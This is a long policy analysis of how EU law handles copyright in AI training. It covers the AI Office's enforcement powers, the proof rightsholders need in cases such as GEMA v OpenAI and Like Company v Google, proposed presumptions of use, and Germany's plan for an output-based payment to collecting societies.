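Even with a complete training-data summary, an illustrator couldn't tell whether a company used a particular drawing. A provider with no proper copyright policy, or with a poor summary, has breached the AI Act, and the AI Office can act against it. The AI Office can demand the provider's internal records, but it doesn't decide whether the provider infringed copyright. National courts decide that, so an illustrator who believes a company copied a drawing unlawfully has to sue in one and bring evidence, most of which the company holds.

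### What the AI Office can do to a provider

The AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main tools:

1. It can request documents and information. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request risks a fine for that alone.
2. It can evaluate a model when the documents don't show whether the provider complies. For this it can demand access to the model and even to the source code.
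3. It can tell the provider to comply, for instance by completing a summary. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw it.
4. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The money would go to the EU budget, so the illustrator would get none of it.

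Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the Office should check whether a provider has fulfilled the two copyright duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The recital leaves the enforcement of copyright itself to existing copyright law. The reason is practical, since no regulator could assess billions of files one by one. To rule on a single picture, the Office would have to find out who owns it, whether and when the owner opted out, where the company made its copy, and what that country's law allows.

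Despite this limit, the Office can object to missing domain names in a summary, since that doesn't require looking at any single work. If a thousand website owners showed that a provider's crawler had ignored their robots.txt files, the Office could treat this as evidence that the provider's policy doesn't work. Recital 108 shouldn't prevent this, because the Office would be judging the policy, not the copying of any one work.

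Bitkom advises rightsholders who suspect a breach to complain, since the authorities can request technical documentation that is more detailed than the public summary. This is sensible, but a complaint achieves less than Bitkom implies. Anyone can write to the AI Office, but the Act gives a formal right to complain about general-purpose models only to companies that build products on them. Bitkom also mentions a "qualified alert", but this comes from a panel of independent scientists and concerns systemic risk. The Office must also keep trade secrets confidential, so a complaint may start an investigation without giving the rightsholder any evidence to use in court.

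In its March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called on the AI Office to enforce the Code of Practice's copyright provisions "robustly". In the preamble, it suggested that an intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office should have the powers and resources to assess whether companies meet their transparency duties. This would create a second supervisor with more experience of copyright than the AI Office.

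The only publicly known step since August 2026 that touches on copyright is the round of formal information requests sent on 24 August. By early December the Office had announced no fine and no finding that a provider had breached its copyright duties. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the missing domain names would make an easy first case.

### What a rightsholder has to prove in court

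To win a copyright case over AI training, a claimant must show that they own the rights, that the company copied the work, and that the copying falls under the law they rely on. If the company invokes the exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, it normally has to show that the exception applies. The dispute is then over whether the company had lawful access to the work and whether the claimant had validly opted out before the copying.

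Rightsholders rarely have trouble proving that they own a work. Proving that an AI company copied it is much harder, because the copying happens on the company's own servers and the company doesn't publish a list of works. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, an article on the German government's plans, that claimants mostly succeed only when they can recognise the work in the model's output.

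Other evidence is weaker. A match in a public dataset such as Common Crawl shows that the company could have used the work, but companies filter such datasets heavily and may have discarded the page. Bitkom also mentions "membership inference", an emerging technique that tests whether a model behaves as if it had seen a text. One version compares how confidently the model predicts the text with how confidently it predicts similar texts that it can't have seen. Even a clear result doesn't show where the company found the text. A model may predict a poem confidently because hundreds of people quoted it online, even if the company's crawler never visited the poet's website.

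A long passage that matches the original word for word is much better evidence, because chance can't plausibly explain it. But models tend to reproduce works that appeared many times in their training data, such as famous speeches or the lyrics of hit songs. A model may never reproduce any of the sixty pictures on the illustrator's personal website, even if the company trained it on all of them. A picture in a similar style proves little, and copyright doesn't protect style.

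Under a 2004 EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a claimant can ask a court to order the other side to hand over evidence it controls, with protection for confidential information. The claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports the claim and specify what evidence the other side holds. An author who has found pages of their novel in a chatbot's answers can probably do that. The illustrator may have no evidence of copying, and needs some to obtain the records that would prove it.

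### GEMA v OpenAI: proof from the chatbot's answers

The German music collecting society GEMA used output from GPT-4 and GPT-4o as evidence when it sued OpenAI in Munich. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Chambers and Partners' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA argued that the models' parameters stored the lyrics and could reproduce them almost identically. OpenAI replied that its models don't store specific texts but reflect statistical patterns.

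On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court found that a model can memorise a protected text, and that a text memorised in the model is already a reproduction. The court also found that the chatbot infringed copyright again when it repeated essential parts of the lyrics to users. The court ordered OpenAI to stop both acts and to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and it held the company liable for damages.

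GEMA's success depended on how easily the models reproduced the lyrics. According to Verfassungsblog, the court stressed that "simple, non-provocative" prompts had been enough and treated this as proof of memorisation. It also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Bitkom describes such reproduction as a rare anomaly in today's models that requires "adversarial prompting", meaning prompts designed to trick the model. Both may be right, because the case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

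The ruling has less bearing on AI training in general than some headlines suggested. The court divided the process into creating the training material, training the model and using it, and the dispute did not cover the first stage. It held that the mining exception covers copies a developer needs for analysis, but not copies that arise because the model memorises a text. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* calls this distinction "a very sharp line". Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that companies may train under the exception, as long as the training doesn't lead to memorisation.

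That reading fits the reasoning better than the claim that all training needs a licence. It would also leave developers in an odd position, because they can't know for certain what a model will memorise until they have trained it. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises lawyers for treating training as one act when it has at least five technical stages. The developer plainly makes ordinary copies at the first stage, when collecting and cleaning the texts, but the judgment didn't deal with that stage.

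OpenAI has appealed. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

The evidence that won this case may become harder to find. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes two techniques that reduce memorisation. In one, the developer randomly leaves some words or word pieces out of what the model learns to predict, so it never learns to produce the whole passage. The other, "machine unlearning", tries to remove the influence of particular content from a finished model. If these methods work well, users will see fewer copied lyrics. The developer will still have copied the songs for training, but songwriters will find that harder to prove.

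### GEMA v Suno: an admission, and American law

The same Munich court decided a second GEMA case in July 2026, against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly, but during the proceedings it admitted using "Forever Young", among others, to develop its model. According to *KI-Urteil*, the court largely ruled for GEMA, banned Suno from reproducing or training on certain works without consent, and ordered it to disclose information about its profits. The judgment is not final, and the court has not yet settled damages.

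Even an admission may not be enough, because the claimant must still show that the copying was illegal. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said in November that the court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States, Cornelißen reports. If so, other companies can learn little about Article 4 from the ban on training, and a rightsholder who sues in Munich over training abroad may have to win under foreign copyright law and its exceptions rather than the EU's.

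### Like Company v Google: where the proof was missing

The Budapest court sent *Like Company v Google*, Case C-250/25, to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025. The Court heard the parties on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google, says the Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges for especially important cases, held the hearing. The judges have been deliberating since Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November, and the Court has not announced a date for the judgment.

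The case shows that an AI answer can be poor evidence that a model was trained on a work, because the answer may contain invented details. In July 2023 one of Like Company's websites reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. According to Rijo, Gemini described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article.

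Szpunar accepted that Gemini had presumably used Like Company's articles to answer users' questions, but found that nothing supported the same assumption about training. Training is harder to trace than a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question about it, because training happens months earlier and mixes the page with billions of others. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the Hungarian court's questions "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious.

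Szpunar thinks Article 4 generally covers training, but within limits. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he says developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as piracy sites and "shadow libraries" of copied books, or bypass technical protection. He accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and a website's terms might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

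Szpunar also pointed to the AI Act's training-data summary as a way for rightsholders to check whether a company respected their opt-out. But a photographer can't tell from the summary whether a company respected their opt-out, only that the company says it respects opt-outs.

Szpunar's test for chatbot answers gives press publishers a clearer way to sue. They can do so if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on bots, or if the answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use. The Court of Justice of the European Union adds in its press release that the provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. Publishers can gather evidence themselves by asking the chatbot about their own articles and keeping the answers. Szpunar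 thinks Like Company's own example probably fails the test.

The first of these grounds requires the publisher to have blocked the bots. Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel argues that this undermines Szpunar's belief that publishers have a strong bargaining position. A publisher that blocks the chatbot risks losing most of its readers, while the chatbot can answer from another newspaper. That seems right for Google, though less so for AI companies that don't run a large search engine.

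On training, there are so far two Munich judgments that aren't final and an opinion that isn't binding. The *LAION* case may be the next chance for an EU-wide answer. It is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which must normally refer an unresolved question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice if its decision depends on the answer.

### How a presumption of use would work

A presumption of use would spare an illustrator from proving that a company used their drawing. Parliament included two versions in its resolution. A third is in a bill that the French senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025. The bill had not become law when Bitkom discussed it in July 2026.

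| | Parliament's formal request | Parliament's preamble | Darcos bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The provider has not "fully complied" with the transparency duties in the resolution | An AI system handles users' queries | Some indication makes the use of the work plausible |
| What the court assumes | The company used protected works for training or for live answers | The system crawled the content | The AI system used the claimant's work |
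| Can the company rebut it? | Yes | Parliament doesn't say | Yes |

The presumption of use that Parliament formally requested works partly as a penalty, because a company that hides its sources would have to defend itself against every plausible claim, while one that documents its training data properly would not. But the presumption would apply to any provider that hasn't "fully" met its transparency duties, and the resolution's preamble includes an itemised list of every protected work among those duties. No large provider publishes such a list. If lawmakers copied Parliament's wording, the presumption would apply to almost every provider from the first day, including those that follow the current template perfectly. A more careful law could tie the presumption to a specific failure, so that a provider that didn't disclose its sources of images, for example, would face the presumption for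 images but not for text.

Under the French bill, the indication can come from how the company developed or deployed the system, or from what the system produced. The bill doesn't require a breach of transparency rules. If the illustrator's website records showed that an AI company's crawler fetched all sixty pictures in 2025, that would probably be enough, and the company would then have to show that it didn't use them. Without a crawler visit, a recognisable output or some other indication, the bill wouldn't help the illustrator. This seems a better trigger than Parliament's, because it filters out claims that have no evidence and doesn't depend on a perfect list.

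A company could rebut the presumption by searching its records for the picture's web address or digital fingerprint and finding no match. It could also show that it finished collecting data before the illustrator published the picture, or that it trained only on licensed collections that don't contain it. Each defense requires good records. A company that kept none would often lose, even if it had never used the picture, so the rule would give companies a strong reason to keep them.

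The illustrator would still not have won the case, because Parliament formally requested only a presumption of use, and use is lawful if Article 4 covers it. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, an illustrator who never opted out gains nothing from the presumption. The presumption also doesn't establish when the company copied the picture, which matters to an illustrator who opted out in 2026, or where, so copying in California could still fall under American law. The preamble says that the presumption would trigger "all applicable legal consequences" for infringement. If that means that courts should presume infringement as well as use, it is a much bigger change, and Parliament left it out of the numbered request.

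Parliament also wants the provider to pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs whenever the rightsholder wins. The 2004 directive already requires the losing side, as a general rule, to pay the winner's reasonable and proportionate costs. Illustrators worry more about the costs of a case they might lose, which the proposal doesn't change.

### Objections to a presumption

Bitkom argues that a presumption is technically unworkable, whether or not companies can rebut it, again citing the lack of a complete index of works. This objection is less convincing here than against a requirement to list every work, because the claimant names the work and the company doesn't need an index of the internet to search its own records for it.

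However, a small developer that relied on other people's datasets could find them hard to search, and could struggle to rebut a presumption about a file it didn't know it had. A law could accept a reasonable search as a rebuttal, or let the developer identify the exact version of a public dataset it used.

Bitkom also says that established legal principles allow such a shift in the burden of proof only in narrow exceptional cases. Courts normally expect claimants to prove their claims, but a common reason for an exception is that only the other side can know the facts, as with training data. The objection is much stronger against an *irrebuttable* presumption, which Bitkom says a recent French proposal would impose on companies that break the EU's transparency rules. A court would have to ignore even conclusive proof that a company hadn't used a work. It is hard to see what would justify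 this, since a fine can punish poor transparency without requiring judges to accept something false.

The economic objection is that a presumption would drive AI development out of Europe. Bitkom says that investors have already cited the Darcos bill as a reason to move capital away from European AI, but doesn't name them. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, treats a rebuttable presumption as a major barrier to data access, alongside a duty to license every piece of content. Treating the two alike seems too harsh, because a presumption doesn't require a company to license anything that Article 4 lets it use for free. But a presumption would bring more lawsuits, and a start-up could spend a lot defending itself against unfounded claims.

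Biga argues more convincingly that copyright still applies to what a finished system generates, even under liberal rules for training, and that the training stage may not be the most effective place to protect creators. Protection at the output stage worked for GEMA's lyrics, but it helps only creators whose work is recognisable in the output, and developers are learning how to prevent that. It gives other creators no remedy when a developer trains on their work against the owner's wishes.

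### Do the fifteen states want a presumption?

The joint statement itself probably does not include this request. The press accounts do not mention it, and report only Weimer's general call for better enforcement. The governments know the idea from the Danish questionnaire of 2025, and some of the fifteen may favour it.

Germany's own later proposal would also move the burden of proof to the company. Cornelißen reports that the German government wants companies that offer models in the EU to show that they complied with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. It also wants a payment that wouldn't depend on proving the use of any particular work. The compliance requirement is broader than a presumption of use in one respect, because the company would have to show that its copying was lawful, not only whether it used a work. How much this helps an individual illustrator will depend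 on whether a court or a regulator such as the AI Office checks the proof.

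## Does any existing duty make AI companies pay?

A provider can meet both of the AI Act's copyright duties without paying anyone. Suppose a developer scrapes only websites that haven't opted out. Its copyright policy describes how its crawler reads robots.txt, and its training-data summary lists its top domains, with "no" ticked for licences. The AI Office would have no grounds to object. The developer could also sign the Code of Practice, since none of the Code's commitments concerns payment.

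If the exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training, developers can copy works under it without paying. They owe money only if they copy outside the exception, for instance by ignoring an opt-out or using a pirated copy. Even then, rightsholders usually have to sue, or credibly threaten to, before they are paid.

### Who gets licences today

AI companies pay rightsholders today mainly through private licences. To get one, a rightsholder needs some leverage, such as an opt-out or paywall that lets it sell permission or access, or a lawsuit that the company may want to settle.

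The clearest examples are in music, where Warner Music and Universal Music have negotiated their own AI licences (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). Warner's deal is with the music generator Suno and Universal's is with its competitor Udio. Each deal also ended a lawsuit. How much of the money reaches the musicians depends on their contracts with the labels.

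Large publishers do fairly well too. Bitkom says, without giving figures, that major AI companies have agreed multi-year partnerships with European publishers and that a market is emerging for restricted data such as paywalled articles. It also says that demand is often highly specialised and that some of those calling for licences don't have the kind of data developers need.

Many individual creators get nothing. UrheberAllianz (2026), an alliance of four German associations that represents about 2,400 film directors, cinematographers, editors and designers, says that the existing rules and opt-outs have brought them no payment for AI uses. GEMA (2026) told the Bundestag in February that AI companies have mostly trained on its members' works without consent or payment. Both groups are campaigning for new payments, and companies rarely publish their licence terms, so nobody can say very precisely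 how the money is spread. But the pattern is what one would expect from how developers value data.

Germany's governing parties agreed in their coalition treaty that authors must be fairly paid for works "necessarily used" in developing generative AI. Bitkom replies that no single work in a Common Crawl snapshot was necessary, only the aggregate. That is true of one illustrator's sixty pictures. A developer can leave them out without making its model worse, so it has no reason to offer the illustrator a licence. But the model would suffer if every illustrator withdrew at once. Bitkom uses the point to argue against a duty to pay for web-scale training, but the point is also a good argument for negotiating collectively, because authors who bargain individually get close to nothing for works that are valuable in total.

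GEMA has tried to bargain this way. According to KI-Codex's *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, GEMA has opted out on behalf of its members since 2024, and in September of that year it offered AI companies a licence for 30% of their net income, plus a minimum fee for each output. A company that thinks it can lawfully train without a licence will find those terms expensive. GEMA's lawsuits against OpenAI and Suno may do more than the offer did to persuade companies to buy licences, if appeal courts uphold the judgments.

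### What Germany has proposed

In November 2025, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig told a copyright conference in Berlin that a change in the law was up for discussion if the licensing market didn't pick up, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Neuer Wind im politischen Diskurs* (2025). At the next conference, on 9 November 2026, she outlined a payment tied to the place where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". The news agency dpa reported on 27 November that the German government had then included the idea in its submission to the Commission's copyright consultation. The government had not published the submission by 28 November, so the details come from the press.

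This is Germany's plan, not the fifteen states' text, and no press account says that the other fourteen governments have endorsed Germany's way of paying for creative work.

According to Cornelißen and Schwarzkopp, the model would work like this:

1. A company offers a generative AI service in the EU, and the service generates text, music, video or other content that competes with human work. The company owes a payment for this, wherever it trained the model.
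2. The company pays collecting societies, such as GEMA for music or VG Wort for writing.
3. The societies deduct their administrative costs and distribute the rest to rightsholders who let companies train on their works for free.
4. Rightsholders who opt out of training get no share. They can negotiate their own licences, as Warner and Universal did.

Germany also wants opt-outs to be easier to declare and to check. Press websites lose readers when chatbots summarise their articles, so Germany asks the Commission to examine whether copyright law has gaps and whether publishers can enforce their existing right.

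Schwarzkopp expects the payment to apply to Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria. Their providers would have to pay even if music-only models fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and therefore outside its copyright duties.

Others proposed the idea before Hubig. The legal scholar Durantaye has proposed a levy on generative AI, distributed through collecting societies, so that part of the profit goes back to artists. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, has outlined a similar claim based on output. Cornelißen reports that Robert Staats, a board member of VG Wort, proposed a version in November 2025 as a personal opinion, and that GEMA has wanted output included since at least February. Cornelißen also points out that the societies would gain a potentially large new source of revenue to administer. This doesn't make them wrong, but it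 is a reason to examine their claims about how efficiently they could distribute the money.

### What is still undecided

Germany has left open most of what would determine how much anyone pays or receives:

- **The rate and what it applies to.** The payment could be a share of revenue, a fee per output, or something else.
- **What counts as competing content.** Cornelißen thinks an advertising text or a generated picture would probably qualify, but finds it completely unclear for software code or a list of test cases.
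- **Which company pays.** If a start-up builds a writing app on OpenAI's model, the law has to say whether the start-up pays, or OpenAI, or both.
- **Models without a service.** People can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no company generates the content or earns revenue from it.
- **Companies that already have licences.** A provider that trains only on licensed pictures might have to pay a second time for the output.
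- **Who has released a work.** Rightsholders who never opted out may count as having made their works available for free, or they may first have to sign up.

The last question is hard because most opt-outs apply to web addresses rather than to individual works. The photographer who opted out in 2026 could get no share of the payment while an AI company trains for free on the festival's copies, or keeps selling a model it trained before the opt-out. To treat this photographer fairly, the law would need opt-outs that apply to works, and probably a rule for past training.

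Enforcement is also unresolved. A justice ministry spokesman gave no answer when asked how Germany would collect from Chinese providers and referred to upcoming EU-level consultations, according to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Urheberrecht*. The Commission's work programme includes a legislative package that touches on copyright, scheduled for the second quarter of 2027, Cornelißen reports. The Commission hasn't published a draft, so it could still leave the German idea out.

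### From a provider's revenue to one illustrator's share

A rough calculation shows which of these choices matter most. All its figures are invented because Germany has published neither a rate nor a formula.

| Step | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's yearly revenue in the EU | – | €2 billion |
| Revenue from competing content | Half of the total | €1 billion |
| Payment to collecting societies | 2% | €20 million |
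| Part set aside for pictures | One fifth | €4 million |
| After administrative costs | 10% deducted | €3.6 million |
| Share per person | 60,000 eligible illustrators and photographers | €60 |

If ten providers of this size paid, each illustrator would get €600 a year. If a single provider paid the 30% that GEMA asks for its music licence, each illustrator would get €900, though a general chatbot company would resist that rate much more than a music service might.

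The second row would probably cause the most trouble. A subscriber pays one monthly price and uses the chatbot to write code, draft emails and make birthday cards. Only the provider has good data on how people use the service, and the less it classifies as competing content, the more it benefits. A flat percentage of all revenue would avoid disputes over classification, but it would also charge for uses that don't compete with any author.

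How societies divide the money matters just as much to an individual. Suppose the 60,000 people have registered 12 million pictures and the society splits the money equally among the pictures, at 30 cents each. An illustrator with sixty pictures would get €18, and one with two hundred would get €60. Paying per picture also rewards people who register many pictures, including ones they made with AI, so a society would need some way to check the pictures.

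Opt-outs affect the result too. If half of the 60,000 opted out and the provider's payment stayed the same, those who remained would get €120 each. That would reward staying in, but providers would argue that fewer free works should mean a smaller payment.

### How the plan compares with the alternatives

| Scheme | What a company pays for | Can an author refuse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
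| Germany's plan | Generating competing content in the EU | Yes, but the author loses the share | Payment doesn't depend on whose works the company used |
| Paid exception for training | Copying works in the EU to train a model | Depends on the law | Misses models trained abroad |
| Mandatory collective licensing | A licence from a collecting society | Usually not individually | Developers may avoid the works it covers |
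| Voluntary licensing | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes | Most authors get no offer |

A paid exception would keep Article 4 but attach a charge to it. Many European countries already do something similar for private copying, putting a levy on devices and storage because nobody can count the copies people make at home. Bitkom considers those levies a poor model, complaining that they differ between countries, cost a lot to administer and litigate, and can make companies pay again for content they have already licensed. The EU would also have to reverse its position from 2019, when lawmakers told member states not to compensate rightsholders for mining.

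Under mandatory collective licensing, developers would need a collecting society's permission and would negotiate the price with it. Bitkom warns that they might instead train only on works that need no licence, such as public-domain books and open-source material, which would make their models worse. This is a serious objection for works that developers can easily replace, like stock photos. It is weaker for current music, because a music service trained only on songs old enough to be out of copyright would have few customers.

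A society that sells licences also has to obtain the rights from its members. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the judgment in GEMA's case against Suno, describes supplementary agreements in which composers transferred to GEMA the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, for both training and output. GEMA had no such agreement with one of the composers. A payment created by law could avoid much of this paperwork, because lawmakers can give the claim directly to the societies.

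Bitkom prefers voluntary licensing, including deals with collecting societies that pay more for higher-quality works. It says a compulsory scheme would replace market prices with "administered, below-market terms". Such terms would hurt Warner and Universal, but not authors who get no licensing offers. The German plan handles this fairly well because it allows individual deals and pays those who are unlikely ever to get one.

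In its March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament leaned towards licensing and found current copyright law insufficient for it. It asked the Commission for a new legal framework and support for collective licensing markets, according to Copyright Agency's *European Parliament adopts resolution backing creative industries on AI* (2026). Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026) attributes this to concern about the heavy use of protected content without authorisation or compensation. Parliament therefore starts from the use of works, whereas Germany starts from what the AI generates. The Commission could combine the two, but it would then have to decide whether a company with a licence still owes the output payment.

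German authors' groups want the law to cover both training and output. Initiative Urheberrecht wants companies to need permission before training, with transparent licensing markets, and to pay for output as well. GEMA also wants the law to cover both. They took these positions before Germany made its submission, which would make authors choose between joining the scheme and letting companies train for free, or keeping control and hoping for a licence. An author with no realistic chance of a licence would value control mostly on principle, and might not give it up for €60 or €600 a year.

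### Does competition from AI justify a payment?

GEMA argues that AI output increasingly competes directly with human works and endangers their creators' livelihoods. This is plausible for background music, stock pictures and routine copywriting, where a buyer often needs something adequate and doesn't care who made it. But GEMA's claim doesn't establish how much income authors have lost, and lawmakers would need at least a rough estimate to set a rate. Advocate General Szpunar saw no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders from training.

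Competition alone is also an unusual reason to owe somebody money. Photographers took work from portrait painters and owed them nothing. Authors can reply that AI companies, unlike photographers, build their products from the works they compete with. That argument is much stronger, but it is about training, which suggests that the payment should depend on what a company trained on. As reported, Germany's payment doesn't depend on that, so a company that trained a music model entirely on public-domain recordings could owe as much as one that used current hits, unless the law makes an exception.

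Bitkom's main legal objection is that a broad payment duty would extend copyright beyond its intended scope. A generated song that copies no protected part of any existing song doesn't infringe copyright, and Bitkom says authors can already sue over output that does copy their work. Germany would indeed be charging for output that copyright doesn't cover.

Lawmakers could defend this by treating output as a convenient measure of the benefit a company gets from training, just as a levy on hard drives stands in for private copies. Or they could admit they are creating a new claim, separate from ordinary copyright. The choice affects how far the law can reach.

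Drexl offers a different justification: AI needs human creativity as an input, so anyone who wants to promote AI must also promote human creators. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung* similarly argues that endlessly recombining the same repertoire makes generated content flatter and worse, and that models need fresh human works to reflect new events and forms of expression. Even companies that need fresh works would each rather let the others pay for them, because if one company supports a thousand new songwriters, its competitors can train on the songs too, as long as the songwriters don't opt out. A payment that every company owes would solve that problem. However, this argument supports funding new work more than paying the owners of old catalogues, and the German plan doesn't distinguish between the two.

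### Can it reach models trained abroad?

Hubig's case for charging on output is strongest when a company trains its model outside the EU. An EU payment for training would be hard to apply to a company that trains in California, as the Munich court's use of American law in the Suno case illustrates. Hubig argues that EU law applies when a model generates content in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A company also couldn't avoid a charge on output by moving its training to another country, whereas a charge on training in Europe would reward that move.

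The payment is harder to defend as compensation for training if the training took place lawfully in the United States, because there may then be no act under EU copyright law to compensate. A separate charge on services in the European market would avoid this problem but look less like copyright and more like a tax whose proceeds go to authors. The EU might still be able to impose it, since it can regulate what companies sell in Europe. But if the charge isn't for training, lawmakers would have to explain why the money goes to rightsholders who released their works for training.

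Bitkom's warning about retaliation is a weaker argument against a charge on sales in Europe than against EU rules for training abroad, because the charge applies equally to European, American and Chinese companies and doesn't regulate what they do at home. The US government may disagree, since American companies would presumably pay most of it.

"Generation in the EU" also needs a definition, because a customer in Berlin may send a request to a server in Virginia. The law could use the customer's location, as sales taxes on digital services do. If it used the server's location, companies could avoid the payment by moving their servers out of the EU.

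### What it would cost European developers

Bitkom argues that small firms can't sustain complex licensing and that new payments would push development out of Europe. These objections apply mostly to licences and charges on training. Under the German plan, a small firm would pay a collecting society instead of negotiating with thousands of authors, and could keep training on works that rightsholders hadn't reserved. That is simpler than licensing, but it would still be a new cost for firms that now pay nothing.

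European companies could still bear more of the cost relative to their size, because they tend to make a larger share of their sales in the EU. In another invented example, a payment of 1% of EU revenue would take 0.8% of total revenue from a developer with 80% of its sales in the EU, but only 0.2% from an American competitor with 20% of its sales there. Lawmakers could exempt the first few million euros of revenue, which would help start-ups while barely reducing what the largest providers pay.

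In the same submission, the German government also warns that new rules could make foundation models, the general models that other services build on, more expensive or less available. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the payment on in their prices. Authors who use AI tools would then pay part of it themselves, as would businesses with subscriptions.

### Who would end up with the money?

Under Germany's model, the payment doesn't depend on which works a company used, so the societies have no obvious way to divide the money. They could go by sales or airplay, which they already measure for music, but then the most successful artists would get most of it. Equal shares would favour occasional authors. Neither method measures what a work contributed to a model, and it may be impossible to measure that for a single work.

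Bitkom objects that it is often unclear who gets what from a levy, and that the money does little good once a collecting society has spread it over many authors. The invented example supports the second point, at least at a rate of 2%. Bitkom also says that pay should reflect the value of the content. In practice, most authors would then get nothing, because the value of one more picture is close to zero. Authors who want a share of the total are unlikely to accept that as fairer.

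Senftleben (2025), in *Das outputbasierte KI-Grundeinkommen*, compares individual licences with an output levy on two criteria, fair pay for creators and culturally diverse AI. A levy is better for diversity, because a company that pays the same whatever it trains on has no reason to leave out Estonian poetry or Portuguese folk songs to save on licences. Which option pays better depends on the creator. A record company with a famous catalogue will probably do better by opting out and negotiating. An illustrator with sixty pictures on a personal website would probably do better under the levy, provided a collecting society represents illustrators in that country and the illustrator knows to register.

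## Why ask for copyright law instead of a stricter AI Act?

A payment like the one Germany proposes needs a law that specifies who owes the money and who may claim it, and the AI Act specifies neither. A provider that breaks the Act's two copyright duties is accountable to the AI Office rather than to the people whose works it used. Copyright law determines which uses need permission and gives each rightsholder their own claim.

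Tripling the AI Act's fines would make companies take their policies and summaries more seriously, but an illustrator who never opted out would still have no claim as long as Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training. If lawmakers instead took generative AI out of Article 4, training on the illustrator's pictures in the EU without a licence would become unlawful, and the illustrator could sue. Providers' duties under the AI Act would also change without an amendment, because Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law as it stands at the time. The AI Office could then fine a provider whose policy ignored the new rule.

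So a change in copyright law also strengthens the AI Act. This is probably the best legal reason for the states' choice, because a stricter AI Act would not change copyright law. The reason is weaker for a payment that lawmakers create outside copyright, since Article 53(1)(c) might not cover it.

Copyright law also covers companies that the AI Act's copyright duties don't, such as makers of music generators that aren't general-purpose models under the Act and firms that use somebody else's model to summarise news articles.

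The AI Act's advantage is that it can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment for training that rests on both copyright law and rules about market access, to get the benefits of each.

The EU could put a payment into the AI Act itself. The Act and EU copyright law both rest largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows laws for the internal market. But the Act would have to define which works count and who is entitled to the payment, which copyright law already does. Article 114 also excludes taxes, which normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so a single government could block one. Supporters of a payment therefore have a good reason to keep it recognisably part of copyright.

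Reopening the AI Act to add copyright duties would also be politically risky, because others might use the occasion to remove existing ones. The 2026 amendment mainly gave companies more time, and simplification is still a priority in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), which reports 12 "Omnibus" packages so far.

### Which changes need a new law

| Possible change | Instrument | Legal basis | Who decides |
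|---|---|---|---|
| Name the edition of Common Crawl; list more domains | Revised template | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The AI Office |
| Check data collected by others; answer complaints by a deadline | Revised Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 56 | The AI Office organises the revision; companies choose whether to sign |
| Give the AI Office more detail about the sources of training data | Delegated act | AI Act, Article 53(6) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
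| Publish a list of files or works; handle complaints whether or not the company signed the Code | Amended AI Act | Article 114 TFEU | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Presume that a company used a work | New directive, or an amendment of the 2004 enforcement directive | Article 114 TFEU | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Narrow Article 4 or attach a payment to it | New directive, or an amendment of the Copyright Directive | Article 114 TFEU | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |

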